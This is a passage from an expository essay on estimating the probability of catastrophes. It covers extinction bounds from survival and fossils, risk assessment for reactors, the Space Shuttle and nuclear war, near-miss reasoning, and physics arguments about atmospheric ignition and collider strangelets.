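A longer timescale means rarer catastrophes, so leaving out survival made the bound weaker than it needed to be. The weaker bound is still useful to someone who doesn't count survival as evidence. At 95% confidence, it puts the chance of sterilisation in the next century at no more than 1 in 25 million, compared with about 1 in 46 million if survival is counted. But the weaker bound depends on the simulation of planet formation and on treating Earth as a typical inhabited planet.

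### Checks that don't rely on our own survival

The fossils of other species provide a separate test, since most of those species could have died out sooner or later than they did without affecting whether humans exist. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for one species. Others are several times lower, and all are well below both bounds from the 200,000-year record. But the highest is above the figure of 1 in 870,000 derived from the genus *Homo*, so the mammal data give less support to that figure. Humans may be safer than most mammals, because they live almost everywhere, are very numerous and eat almost anything.

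Our closer relatives seem to have survived for somewhat less time. *Temporal ranges and ancestry in the hominin fossil record* (Robinson, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) estimates that hominin species lasted about 970,000 years on average, less than most figures for mammals. Van Holstein and Foley's dates allow a similar calculation for 17 hominin species, of which 16 are extinct and our own is included as a censored case. Dividing the 16 extinctions by the total time the 17 species existed gives one extinction per 1.0 to 1.3 million species-years, depending on how the model treats gaps in the record. The uncorrected fossil dates give a rate about twice as high.

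Even the fossil record is truncated, because a species that lasted only briefly is less likely to have left any fossils. The true extinction rate may therefore be higher. But our own ancestors probably helped drive some of these species to extinction, which would make the natural rate lower.

The frequencies of known hazards provide another check. According to estimates listed by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, an asteroid at least 5 kilometres wide hits Earth about once in 6 million years, and a flood basalt, an enormous outpouring of lava, occurs about once in 32 million. Dangerous supernovae occur about once in 100 million years and gamma-ray bursts about once in 170 million. Even if every such event killed everyone, their combined extinction risk would be only about 1 in 5 million per year.

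Supervolcanoes are the difficult case. One recent estimate is that an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happens every 17,000 years. This rate is slightly below the bound of 1 in 14,000 a year, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that it exceeds it. It is above their tighter bound of 1 in 87,000, which can hold only if fewer than about one in five such eruptions would cause extinction. That seems likely. The Toba eruption was the most severe of the past two million years, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it. Most great apes also show no sign of a population collapse at that time. If Toba had nearly killed off humanity and we had survived only by luck, we would expect other species to have suffered too.

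Astronomers can now estimate the risk from asteroids by searching for the objects themselves instead of relying on Earth's past. In 2010, Ćirković and colleagues already considered such searches more important than counting craters. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid wider than a kilometre hits Earth in the next century at about 1 in 120,000. The long-run frequency of one impact per 500,000 years would give 1 in 5,000. Ord's estimate is lower because astronomers have found most of these asteroids and calculated their paths.

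The Moon's craters record impacts whether or not life survives there, and they erode far more slowly than Earth's. In principle, they could show whether Earth has had unusually few impacts. Ćirković and colleagues saw two practical obstacles. Nobody could date large numbers of lunar craters precisely, and most of the big ones come from a period of heavy bombardment about 4 billion years ago. Counting craters by size doesn't require dates, but it gives only an average impact rate over the Moon's history, which could hide large changes.

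### Dangers our ancestors did not face

All the bounds on human extinction risk assume that the risk today is no higher than it was on average in the past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that if the rate varied, their method bounds its average over the whole record, and that average can hide a recent rise. The evidence that limits a constant rate to 1 in 87,000 a year over 200,000 years would also allow a rate of zero until a century ago and 2.3% a year since then.

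Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that this matters even for natural hazards. Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions are probably about as frequent as they used to be, but people now live very differently. Hunter-gatherers would hardly have noticed a solar storm strong enough to damage a power grid. Baum is also concerned with the collapse of civilisation, which has existed for only about 10,000 years. By the same calculation, a record of that length gives only a weak upper bound on the yearly risk of collapse, 1 in 4,300, and modern global civilisation is far younger.

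Modern conditions may also have made extinction less likely, since billions of people are now spread over every continent. Baum's argument is therefore stronger for collapse than for extinction. The old record still helps in assessing natural hazards that technology has made worse. Given the bounds, a claim that a natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ending humanity implies that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, and perhaps by more than 870. The claim then depends on whether air travel and crowded cities could have that large an effect.

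Humanity's survival before a danger existed puts no bound on the extinction risk from that danger. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and with a relative likelihood cutoff of one in ten, 81 years of survival rule out only extinction rates above about 2.8% a year. This bound is weak because the record is short, and its weakness isn't evidence that the danger is great. Survival alone would give the same bound for the microwave oven, which also dates from 1945.

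Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but acknowledge that this is much more speculative. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause human extinction, the lower of those odds implies a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. This result depends heavily on the assumed one in 1,000. If only one nuclear war in a million would cause extinction, the chance would have been 1 in 3 million, lower even than the bound from the genus *Homo*.

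## Can near misses and component failures stand in for the missing catastrophe?

The smaller failures that could lead to a catastrophe have often happened even when the catastrophe has not. Reactors rarely melt down, but plants lose outside power, and their pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. Probabilistic risk assessment uses such counts to estimate the chance of an accident. An analyst describes the accident as a chain of events, estimates how likely each event is given the ones before it, and multiplies these probabilities.

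### Building an accident from its parts

The chain starts with an initiating event, a disturbance that will cause harm unless something stops it. An event tree maps what can happen next, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. Every path ends safely or in an accident. To estimate the chance that a safeguard fails, the analyst draws a fault tree, which works backwards from that failure to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The chances of these faults roughly add up if any one of them is enough to cause the failure, and multiply if all of them must occur together and they are independent.

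Suppose a plant loses outside power once a year and has three backup pumps, any of which can cool it alone. The fault tree for each pump includes a motor that fails on 0.4% of demands, a valve that fails on 0.3% and a control circuit that fails on 0.3%, so the pump fails about 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, all three fail on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of demands, or one in a million. A thousand tests of each pump would be enough to estimate the 1% fairly well, but by the rule of three, it would take 3 million demands on the whole system without a failure to support the one-in-a-million figure.

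That saving depends entirely on the failures being independent, as it does with separately written versions of a program. But a flood could disable all three pumps if they stand in the same basement, or a technician could make the same mistake on each. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause disables several safeguards. Suppose 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that also disables the other two. All three then fail together on 0.05 × 0.01 of demands, or about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times as often as if their failures were independent. A fourth pump with the same weakness would barely change this figure.

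To bring the risk back down to one in a million, the pumps could share no more than about one failure in 10,000. Confirming this would take about 30,000 failures of one pump without a joint failure. That would require about 3 million demands, as many as testing the whole system directly. A fault tree can reveal a shared cause that engineers already know about, such as a power supply under all three pumps. For causes they haven't thought of, they have to rely on judgement or experience with similar equipment.

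### Core melts, predicted and observed

In 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission had no such model, so it polled experts on the chance of a severe reactor accident. They put it at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

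The first detailed model came in 1975 with the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known as WASH-1400, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. According to an NRC history, the study's fault trees uncovered unexpected weaknesses, but the odds could be realistic only if engineers had enough data and could imagine every important route to an accident that had never happened.

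*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares the predicted rate of core-melt accidents with the actual rate. Commercial reactors worldwide had three such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the prediction.

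Benjamin and colleagues also count only one of the three accidents, Fukushima, as a known risk that the model could have covered. Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, which the study had left out. Chernobyl began with operator errors beyond the scope of the risk analyses of the time. Counting only Fukushima gives a rate of 1 in 15,000, close to the prediction. A single accident is weak support, since it is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 600,000. But if Benjamin and colleagues are right, the study's main error was omitting causes like those at the other two plants.

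The comparison depends heavily on which accidents and reactors one counts. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* finds ten events with any damage to a reactor core in more than 19,000 reactor-years, but argues that the true risk is well below this rate. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least that many accidents if the figure of 1 in 20,000 were correct and accidents were independent.

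| What is counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance at a true rate of 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core melts, early years (Benjamin and colleagues) | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1.8% |
| Core melts, all years (Benjamin and colleagues) | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| Any core damage (Visualizing Energy) | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 14 million |

The prediction looks somewhat low by one count and impossible by another. Even the larger count doesn't show that it was wrong, because WASH-1400 estimated the rate of core melts in American commercial plants, not of all core damage in all reactors. At that rate, the chance of at least one melt in 4,000 reactor-years is 18%, so a single American accident would be little evidence against the estimate.

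Analysts also disagreed about the denominator. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, compared the study with the experience of American commercial reactors, then of similar reactors worldwide, and then of those plus US Navy reactors. Five years before the Chernobyl accident, it concluded that the study had not underestimated the chance of a core melt.

At Fukushima, one tsunami led to core melts in three reactors. Counting reactors instead of accidents gives five melts in 15,000 reactor-years, but treating the five as independent would repeat the mistake about the pumps. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* argues that accidents are not independent over time either. It uses a method that gives recent events more weight, and finds that Fukushima caused a tenfold increase in the estimated chance of a core melt somewhere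 in the world in the following year. Rose and Sweeting estimate one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and find little or no sign that the industry learned from past accidents.

More recent models give much lower accident rates than the historical record. *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) contrasts a rate of about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year from past events with 1 in a million from safety models. For a world fleet of 400 reactors, the first rate implies a major accident every 25 years, and the second implies one every 2,500 years.

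*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) was the NRC's response to such comparisons. Critics had complained that the models gave far lower risk estimates than accident counts did, and that the models had failed to predict the Fukushima accident. George Apostolakis, the commissioner who started the project, thought the first complaint relied on an oversimplified analysis and the second on a misunderstanding of what the models are. Siu and colleagues stress that the NRC never bases its decisions on model results alone.

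A worldwide count does average over different designs, and engineers fix some of the weaknesses that accidents reveal. But an earlier study by the NRC itself, which modelled five American plants, advised caution about any core-damage estimate below 1 in 100,000 a year. It noted that later experience had revealed common-cause failures and links between systems that analysts had recognised less well at the time of WASH-1400. (The same experience had also revealed new ways to stop an accident in progress.)

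### Turning a near miss into a probability

Since 1979, the NRC has run the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which searches the operating records of American plants for events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. An analyst maps the failures that occurred onto the accident sequences in a risk model and calculates the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

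Some problems come to light without an initiating event, for example when an inspector finds that a pump has been out of order for a month. For these, the NRC calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Either kind of event counts as a precursor if the probability calculated for it is at least one in a million. Most reports fall well below that threshold. The staff screened out 141 of the 165 event reports for 2024 and analysed the other 24 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

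Suppose the plant with three pumps loses outside power, one pump fails, and another cools the reactor. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that the other two would also have failed is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If all three share 5% of their failures, the chance is about 1 in 20. The assumption about common causes therefore changes the near miss's score 500-fold, unless investigators can find out why the first pump failed. An event may get no meaningful score if the model omits the sequence it belongs to.

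The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 had a conditional probability of core damage above one in a million, 26 exceeded one in 1,000, and three exceeded one in ten, among them a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. The sum of these probabilities is the number of core-damage accidents to expect from such a set of events. The published thresholds put that sum between about 0.36 and 3.6. At either extreme, the three most serious events contribute 84% of it, so the estimate depends mainly on how their probabilities are judged.

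### The Space Shuttle before and after its accidents

By January 1986, the Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, a record that by itself was consistent with a loss rate as high as about 12% per flight. Challenger broke apart on the 25th flight, after hot gas escaped past a rubber O-ring seal in one of its booster rockets. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official inquiry, reports that working engineers at NASA had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers had put it at about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA would expect to lose one Shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

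NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 1 in 1.1 million. The engineers' estimate fits the record well.

A simple count of failures among other rockets would also have given a good estimate. According to Feynman, the range safety officer found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. Since each Shuttle used two boosters, these figures imply a risk of 1 in 25 to 1 in 50 per flight from the boosters alone. NASA officials objected that the count came from uncrewed rockets, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the probability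 was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

NASA later estimated the Shuttle's risk at each stage by applying its final risk model, which included 30 years of lessons, to the earlier designs (Hamlin 2011, *Shuttle Risk Progression*). The risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and then fell in steps after the accidents. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the total risk also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, because more debris then struck the Shuttle.

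Benjamin and colleagues give a reconstructed risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays press figures of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, and 1 in 90 at the end of the programme. On those figures, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was only about 7%. Either the programme was lucky or the reconstructed risk is somewhat too high, which is possible because analysts built the model after they knew how Challenger and Columbia had been lost.

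The reconstruction also shows roughly how much risk a component model would have missed. Benjamin and colleagues reran the model without the knowledge gained from the two accidents. Just before Challenger's last flight, the full risk was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have found. They also find that the initial failure rate was about ten times the rate from known risks for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, and about three times for the American Atlas. Delta had almost no gap because its engineers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable in its predecessor, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches.

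In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) attribute part of the gap to component models usually describing a mature vehicle, after testing and early flights have removed many of its faults. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, point to human error, which such models tend to neglect. A count of hardware failures would not include the error that left a Titan rocket's satellite in a useless orbit in 1999. Someone had entered a wrong exponent in the flight software, and several checks failed to catch it.

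Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin to a component model's result to account for unknown and underappreciated risks. They derive it from programmes that had many failures and corrected the cause of each. In their data, a new rocket's chance of failure typically halved after about 40 flights. A process that ends at its first failure allows no such corrections, so its component model stays at the stage where the Shuttle's estimate was too low by a factor of five.

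### The missing link to nuclear war

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, applied the same method to nuclear deterrence. *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (Hellman 2012) divides the route to full-scale war into four steps: an event occurs that could start a major crisis over Cuba, the event does start one, someone uses a nuclear weapon, and the exchange becomes a full-scale war. Hellman calls the resulting estimate a lower bound because it ignores every other cause of war.

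*Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), a report on Hellman's work, gives his numbers for the first three steps. Hellman found three potential initiating events, including the deployment of American missiles in Turkey from 1961, and put their rate at 6% a year. One of the three led to a major crisis, so he put the chance of an initiating event leading to one at 33%. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%. Multiplying these numbers gives a 0.2% to 1% chance each year of a crisis that leads to the use of a nuclear weapon.

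Each step has less data than the one before. One crisis from three events is compatible with any probability from about 1% to 91%. For the third step, Hellman had only one crisis, which ended without nuclear use and so rules out only probabilities above 95%. His range of 10% to 50% is a judgement based on what happened during the Cuban missile crisis. The fourth step, from first use to full-scale war, has no cases because nuclear-armed states have never used these weapons against each other. Estimating the chance of human extinction requires one more step, from full-scale war to the death of everyone, which also has no data.

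A later report, *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022), compares the danger before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the danger during the war to playing once a year. If the gun has six chambers, the risk rises from about 1% to 17% a year. There have still been no crises that crossed the nuclear threshold, so this fifteenfold increase isn't based on a new count of them.

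Baum, De Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A model for the probability of nuclear war*, cover many more routes, including false alarms and deliberate first strikes, and list 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war. They argue that the probability can be quantified, but they do not quantify it because that would take more detailed analysis than one paper can provide. A longer list of incidents helps with estimating the early links, but it adds no case in which an incident led to nuclear war.

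Known incidents are also a biased sample. Andrew Bennett notes that governments keep many close calls secret, so a better public list could help establish a lower bound on the risk but not a precise estimate. Even routine alarms are hard to count. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, found little public data on how often American officers held conferences to assess possible missile attacks, or on the Soviet and Russian equivalents.

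### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Another approach does without the chain and asks how quickly disasters become rarer as they become larger. Extreme-value statistics provides a curve for this. For many kinds of process, the sizes of events above a high enough threshold u approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(size > x, given size > u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ measures how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the chance of exceeding x falls roughly as x^(−α) for large x, with α = 1/ξ. An analyst estimates σ and ξ from the moderately large events on record and uses them to calculate the chance of an event larger than any so far.

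Suppose industrial accidents that cost more than $10 million happen once a year, and their costs follow the simple power law with α equal to 1. An accident costing more than $1 billion, a hundred times the threshold, should then happen once in 100 years. But an estimate of α from 50 accidents has a margin of error of about 0.28, so the interval could be anywhere from 27 to 360 years. For an accident costing more than $100 billion, the range widens to between about 760 and 130,000 years. The estimate becomes less precise as the size of the event moves further beyond the data, and terminal failures are usually very far beyond it.

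*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) makes a statistical estimate of this kind. With 388 reactors running, it finds a 50% chance that an accident at least as costly as Fukushima happens within 60 to 150 years, or about one such accident per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years. It also finds that nuclear accidents have become less frequent but more severe. If so, the tail is changing, and a curve fitted to older and recent accidents together may describe neither period well.

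Extrapolation fails when the largest events have a different cause from the smaller ones. Suppose a town has measured its river for a century, and the curve fitted to its rain floods predicts a flood above 10 metres once in 10,000 years. Upstream is a dam with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of bursting, which would send 12 metres of water through the town. There is a 90% chance that the century of measurements contains no burst, and the dam does not affect how well the rain floods fit the curve. The real risk of a flood above 10 metres is about eleven times the estimate, but the analyst can discover this only by investigating the dam.

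The method's suitability for a terminal failure therefore depends on whether that failure would have the same causes as smaller ones. It works for asteroids, because large ones hit Earth for the same reasons as small ones. An epidemic that killed everyone might not be a larger version of those that killed millions, because it would also have to reach isolated people and overcome every natural resistance. A heavy-tailed distribution fitted to epidemic deaths also has no upper limit, so it gives some probability to more deaths than there are people.

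### What a near miss is evidence of

Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* describes several moments in the Cuban missile crisis when missteps, incomplete information or the actions of subordinates could have led to nuclear war. One can read them as evidence that deterrence nearly failed or, since something stopped the escalation each time, as evidence that the safeguards worked.

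Both readings can be correct, because a near miss is evidence about two quantities. The hazard is the rate of dangerous events multiplied by the chance that one gets past the safeguards. Each near miss raises the estimate of that rate and lowers the estimate of that chance. Suppose the safeguards have stopped every dangerous event for 20 years. The table compares two analysts who both use the observed rate of dangerous events. One already knows that 1 event in 10 gets through. The other knows nothing about the safeguards and gives that chance a uniform prior.

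| Dangerous events in 20 years, all stopped | Yearly hazard if 1 in 10 is known to get through | Yearly hazard if nothing is known about the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 4.5% |

For the first analyst, ten times as many near misses mean ten times the danger, because she already knows how often one is fatal and only has to count them, as Jack did with eruptions. For the second, the two effects nearly cancel, and as the number of near misses grows, the estimate approaches 5% a year, or one failure per 20 years of record. That is about what someone would estimate from 20 safe years without knowing of any near misses. A count of near misses therefore adds little unless there is independent evidence of how good the safeguards are.

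If the analyst instead knows the rate of dangerous events from other sources, near misses can only reassure her. If a plant has lost outside power every year for 20 years and cooled its reactor each time, the twentieth loss adds to a good record and shouldn't count as a warning.

She can learn more from the details of an event than from the count. An incident in which two of three pumps failed reveals more weakness than one in which all three worked. But even this evidence can be missing when the danger comes from a common cause. If 5% of failures are shared, as in the earlier example, all three pumps fail about once in 2,000 demands, while exactly two fail about once in 3,700. The accident is more likely than the closest near miss, so people who wait for that near miss as a warning will probably see the accident first.

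There were warnings before the Challenger accident. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings on earlier shuttle flights, and officials treated the success of those flights as evidence that erosion was safe. They claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman objected that the design called for no erosion. If a crack goes a third of the way through a bridge beam, he argued, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Nobody understood why erosion was worse on some flights than on others, so nobody could predict how deep it might go on the next one.

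Those flights were still some evidence against a very high chance of failure. But the officials were wrong to use the outcome to dismiss what the damage had shown about the seals.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley describe experiments on this reaction in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked people to judge a fictional manager who had cut corners on an uncrewed spacecraft. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third it ran into trouble and succeeded only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and better than the one who failed, although the decisions were the same in all three versions.

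In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on through a dust storm that might wreck it. They were more willing to drive if they had heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Everyone had received the same odds of damage, so the earlier escapes gave them no reason to take the risk unless they distrusted those odds.

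## Can physics bound a risk before anyone takes it?

A new technology has no accidents or near misses to count before its first use. Physicists faced this problem with the atomic bomb and with particle colliders, when they had to judge in advance whether an experiment could destroy the world. Both times they relied on mechanistic estimates, which are probabilities or bounds derived from how a system works instead of from its past failures.

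### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic explosion might set off a far larger one in the air around it. Nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If this energy heated the nearby air enough for more nuclei to fuse, the reaction could spread around the planet. Hydrogen in the oceans raised a similar concern. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that the group immediately did further calculations, which convinced Teller and the others that a runaway explosion was impossible.

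The best-known version of the argument is LA-602, a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote at Los Alamos in 1946, the year after the first test. It compares how fast a hot region gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy, because a nuclear fire can spread only if the gain is faster than the loss.

Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how a region of air heated by fusion loses energy. The nuclei produced by a fusion reaction share their energy quickly with other nuclei, and more slowly with the much lighter electrons. As the electrons scatter, they give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape and the region cools.

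Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nuclei fused whenever they touched and that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most any likely reaction could give. Even then, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees.

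No bomb could get the air nearly that hot. In a small hot region, the products of fusion would escape into cold air before they gave up their energy, so the bomb would have to heat a sphere with a radius of about 57 metres. That would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into heating the air. In the first test, about one kilogram underwent fission. In a larger hot region, X-rays would also pick up energy from electrons on their way out, which would cool the region faster.

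The uncertain inputs in the 1946 report were all set on the dangerous side, so better measurements were likely to increase the safety margin. They did in the 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rates with a new accelerator and found that nitrogen nuclei fused less often than assumed.

Exaggerating the known quantities does not protect against an effect that the calculation omits. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged a remote possibility that the atmosphere could burn in some less simple way. They recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also noted that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world.

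Wiescher and Langanke point out one reaction that the report omitted. Neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, and by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled its share in the atmosphere. This reaction could not ignite the air, but the omission shows that three experts could leave out a real effect.

The 1946 margin also depended on the size of the bombs then planned. In 1961, the Soviet Union exploded one 2,500 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated what it would take to ignite the planet. They found that the oceans would need about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain. Even then, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the yield of the Soviet one. These margins leave much more room for error than the 1946 factor of 1.6.

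### The three-in-a-million story

None of these calculations gives a probability. A safety factor of 1.6 means that losses exceed gains by 60% under the stated assumptions, but it does not measure how likely those assumptions are to be wrong.

Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces one famous figure to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

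Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure. LA-602 contains no estimate of the risk and no results from which to derive one. In 2000, Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, about the figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

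Compton never corrected Buck, so Kent thinks Compton probably did say something of the kind. If so, the figure is the risk Compton would have accepted during the war, not a measure of the actual risk.

When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe answered in print, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." That may be true of nature but, as Bostrom noted about the same case, people deciding before the first test had only their best estimate. Ord points out that wartime secrecy prevented any outside review, and that the scientists had a motive to find the bomb safe because it would greatly benefit their country.

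### What a collider might create

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people worried that it might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea but added that the machine might conceivably produce strangelets.

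Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks, while a strangelet would also contain strange quarks. Some theorists had suggested that such matter could be more stable than ordinary matter. A positively charged strangelet would repel the nuclei around it, but a negatively charged one would attract and absorb them, growing until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter.

Kent lists five conditions for this disaster:

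1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Some strangelets with negative charge are stable enough to last.
3. Collisions at RHIC can produce them.
4. They survive being slowed down by the surrounding matter.
5. They then fuse with nuclei and grow without limit.

Physicists generally found the theoretical case against the first three convincing, but Kent considers the other two plausible if those three were true. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes a similar chain from the physicists Glashow and Wilson, who call the existence of strangelets conceivable, their stability unlikely, and their production at RHIC exceedingly unlikely. Like LA-602, the chain contains no probabilities.

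Another concern was that a violent enough collision might trigger vacuum decay. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, most of the worry shifted to black holes. In some theories, space has extra dimensions in which gravity becomes strong at very short distances, so a collision could squeeze matter into a microscopic black hole. Stephen Hawking's theory predicts that such a hole would evaporate at once, but nobody had observed this, and critics asked what would happen if it didn't.

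Theory alone could not settle all of this, because models of strange matter disagree widely about its stability and charge (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, 2008). Physicists therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on which model was right.

### Collisions that nature has already made

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and many collide with more energy than any human machine can produce. They have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, they should have destroyed many already. Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument in 1983 against the fear that a collider might trigger vacuum decay.

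The argument gives collider physicists a far longer record without a catastrophe than their own experiments do. The LHC began colliding protons in 2009, and by the method behind the rule of three, sixteen years without a catastrophe support only an upper bound of about 17% a year on the risk.

If Earth's survival were the only evidence, Thomas's dispute with Tegmark and Bostrom would arise again. Nobody could watch vacuum decay from a distance, so Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation instead. But if a strangelet or black hole consumed a distant star, astronomers would still be alive to notice. If cosmic rays quickly destroyed white dwarfs or neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars, astronomers would find no old ones. They do find old ones, though they could have found none. The Moon's survival is similar but weaker evidence, because its conversion into strange matter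 might have released enough energy to kill everyone on Earth.

This record applies to colliders only if natural collisions match artificial ones in the ways that matter, and they differ in one of them. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest on the Moon, whatever they create keeps moving at high speed. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their momenta largely cancel, so the product can be nearly at rest. A fast strangelet might break up before it slowed down, and a fast black hole might pass through the Moon, but a slow strangelet or black hole might stay inside the Earth and grow. The Moon could therefore have survived billions of years of cosmic rays even if colliders were dangerous, and only a model of how fast-moving strangelets and black holes behave in matter can rule this out.

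Two groups tried to fill this gap for RHIC. Busza and colleagues, whose review Brookhaven published, used the survival of the Moon and made three different sets of assumptions about how strangelets form. Dar and colleagues, at CERN, considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If these collisions produced strangelets, some would be slow. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow them further, and newly forming stars would absorb them. The strangelets would then destroy those stars in explosions that astronomers would see as supernovae. Since supernovae are rare, dangerous strangelets must be rare too.

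Kent reports the following bounds for a ten-year run of RHIC. The last column multiplies each by a world population of six billion.

| Evidence | Upper bound on the chance of catastrophe | Upper bound on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, first set of assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Moon, second set | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon, third set | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Supernovae, if Earth is destroyed quickly | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
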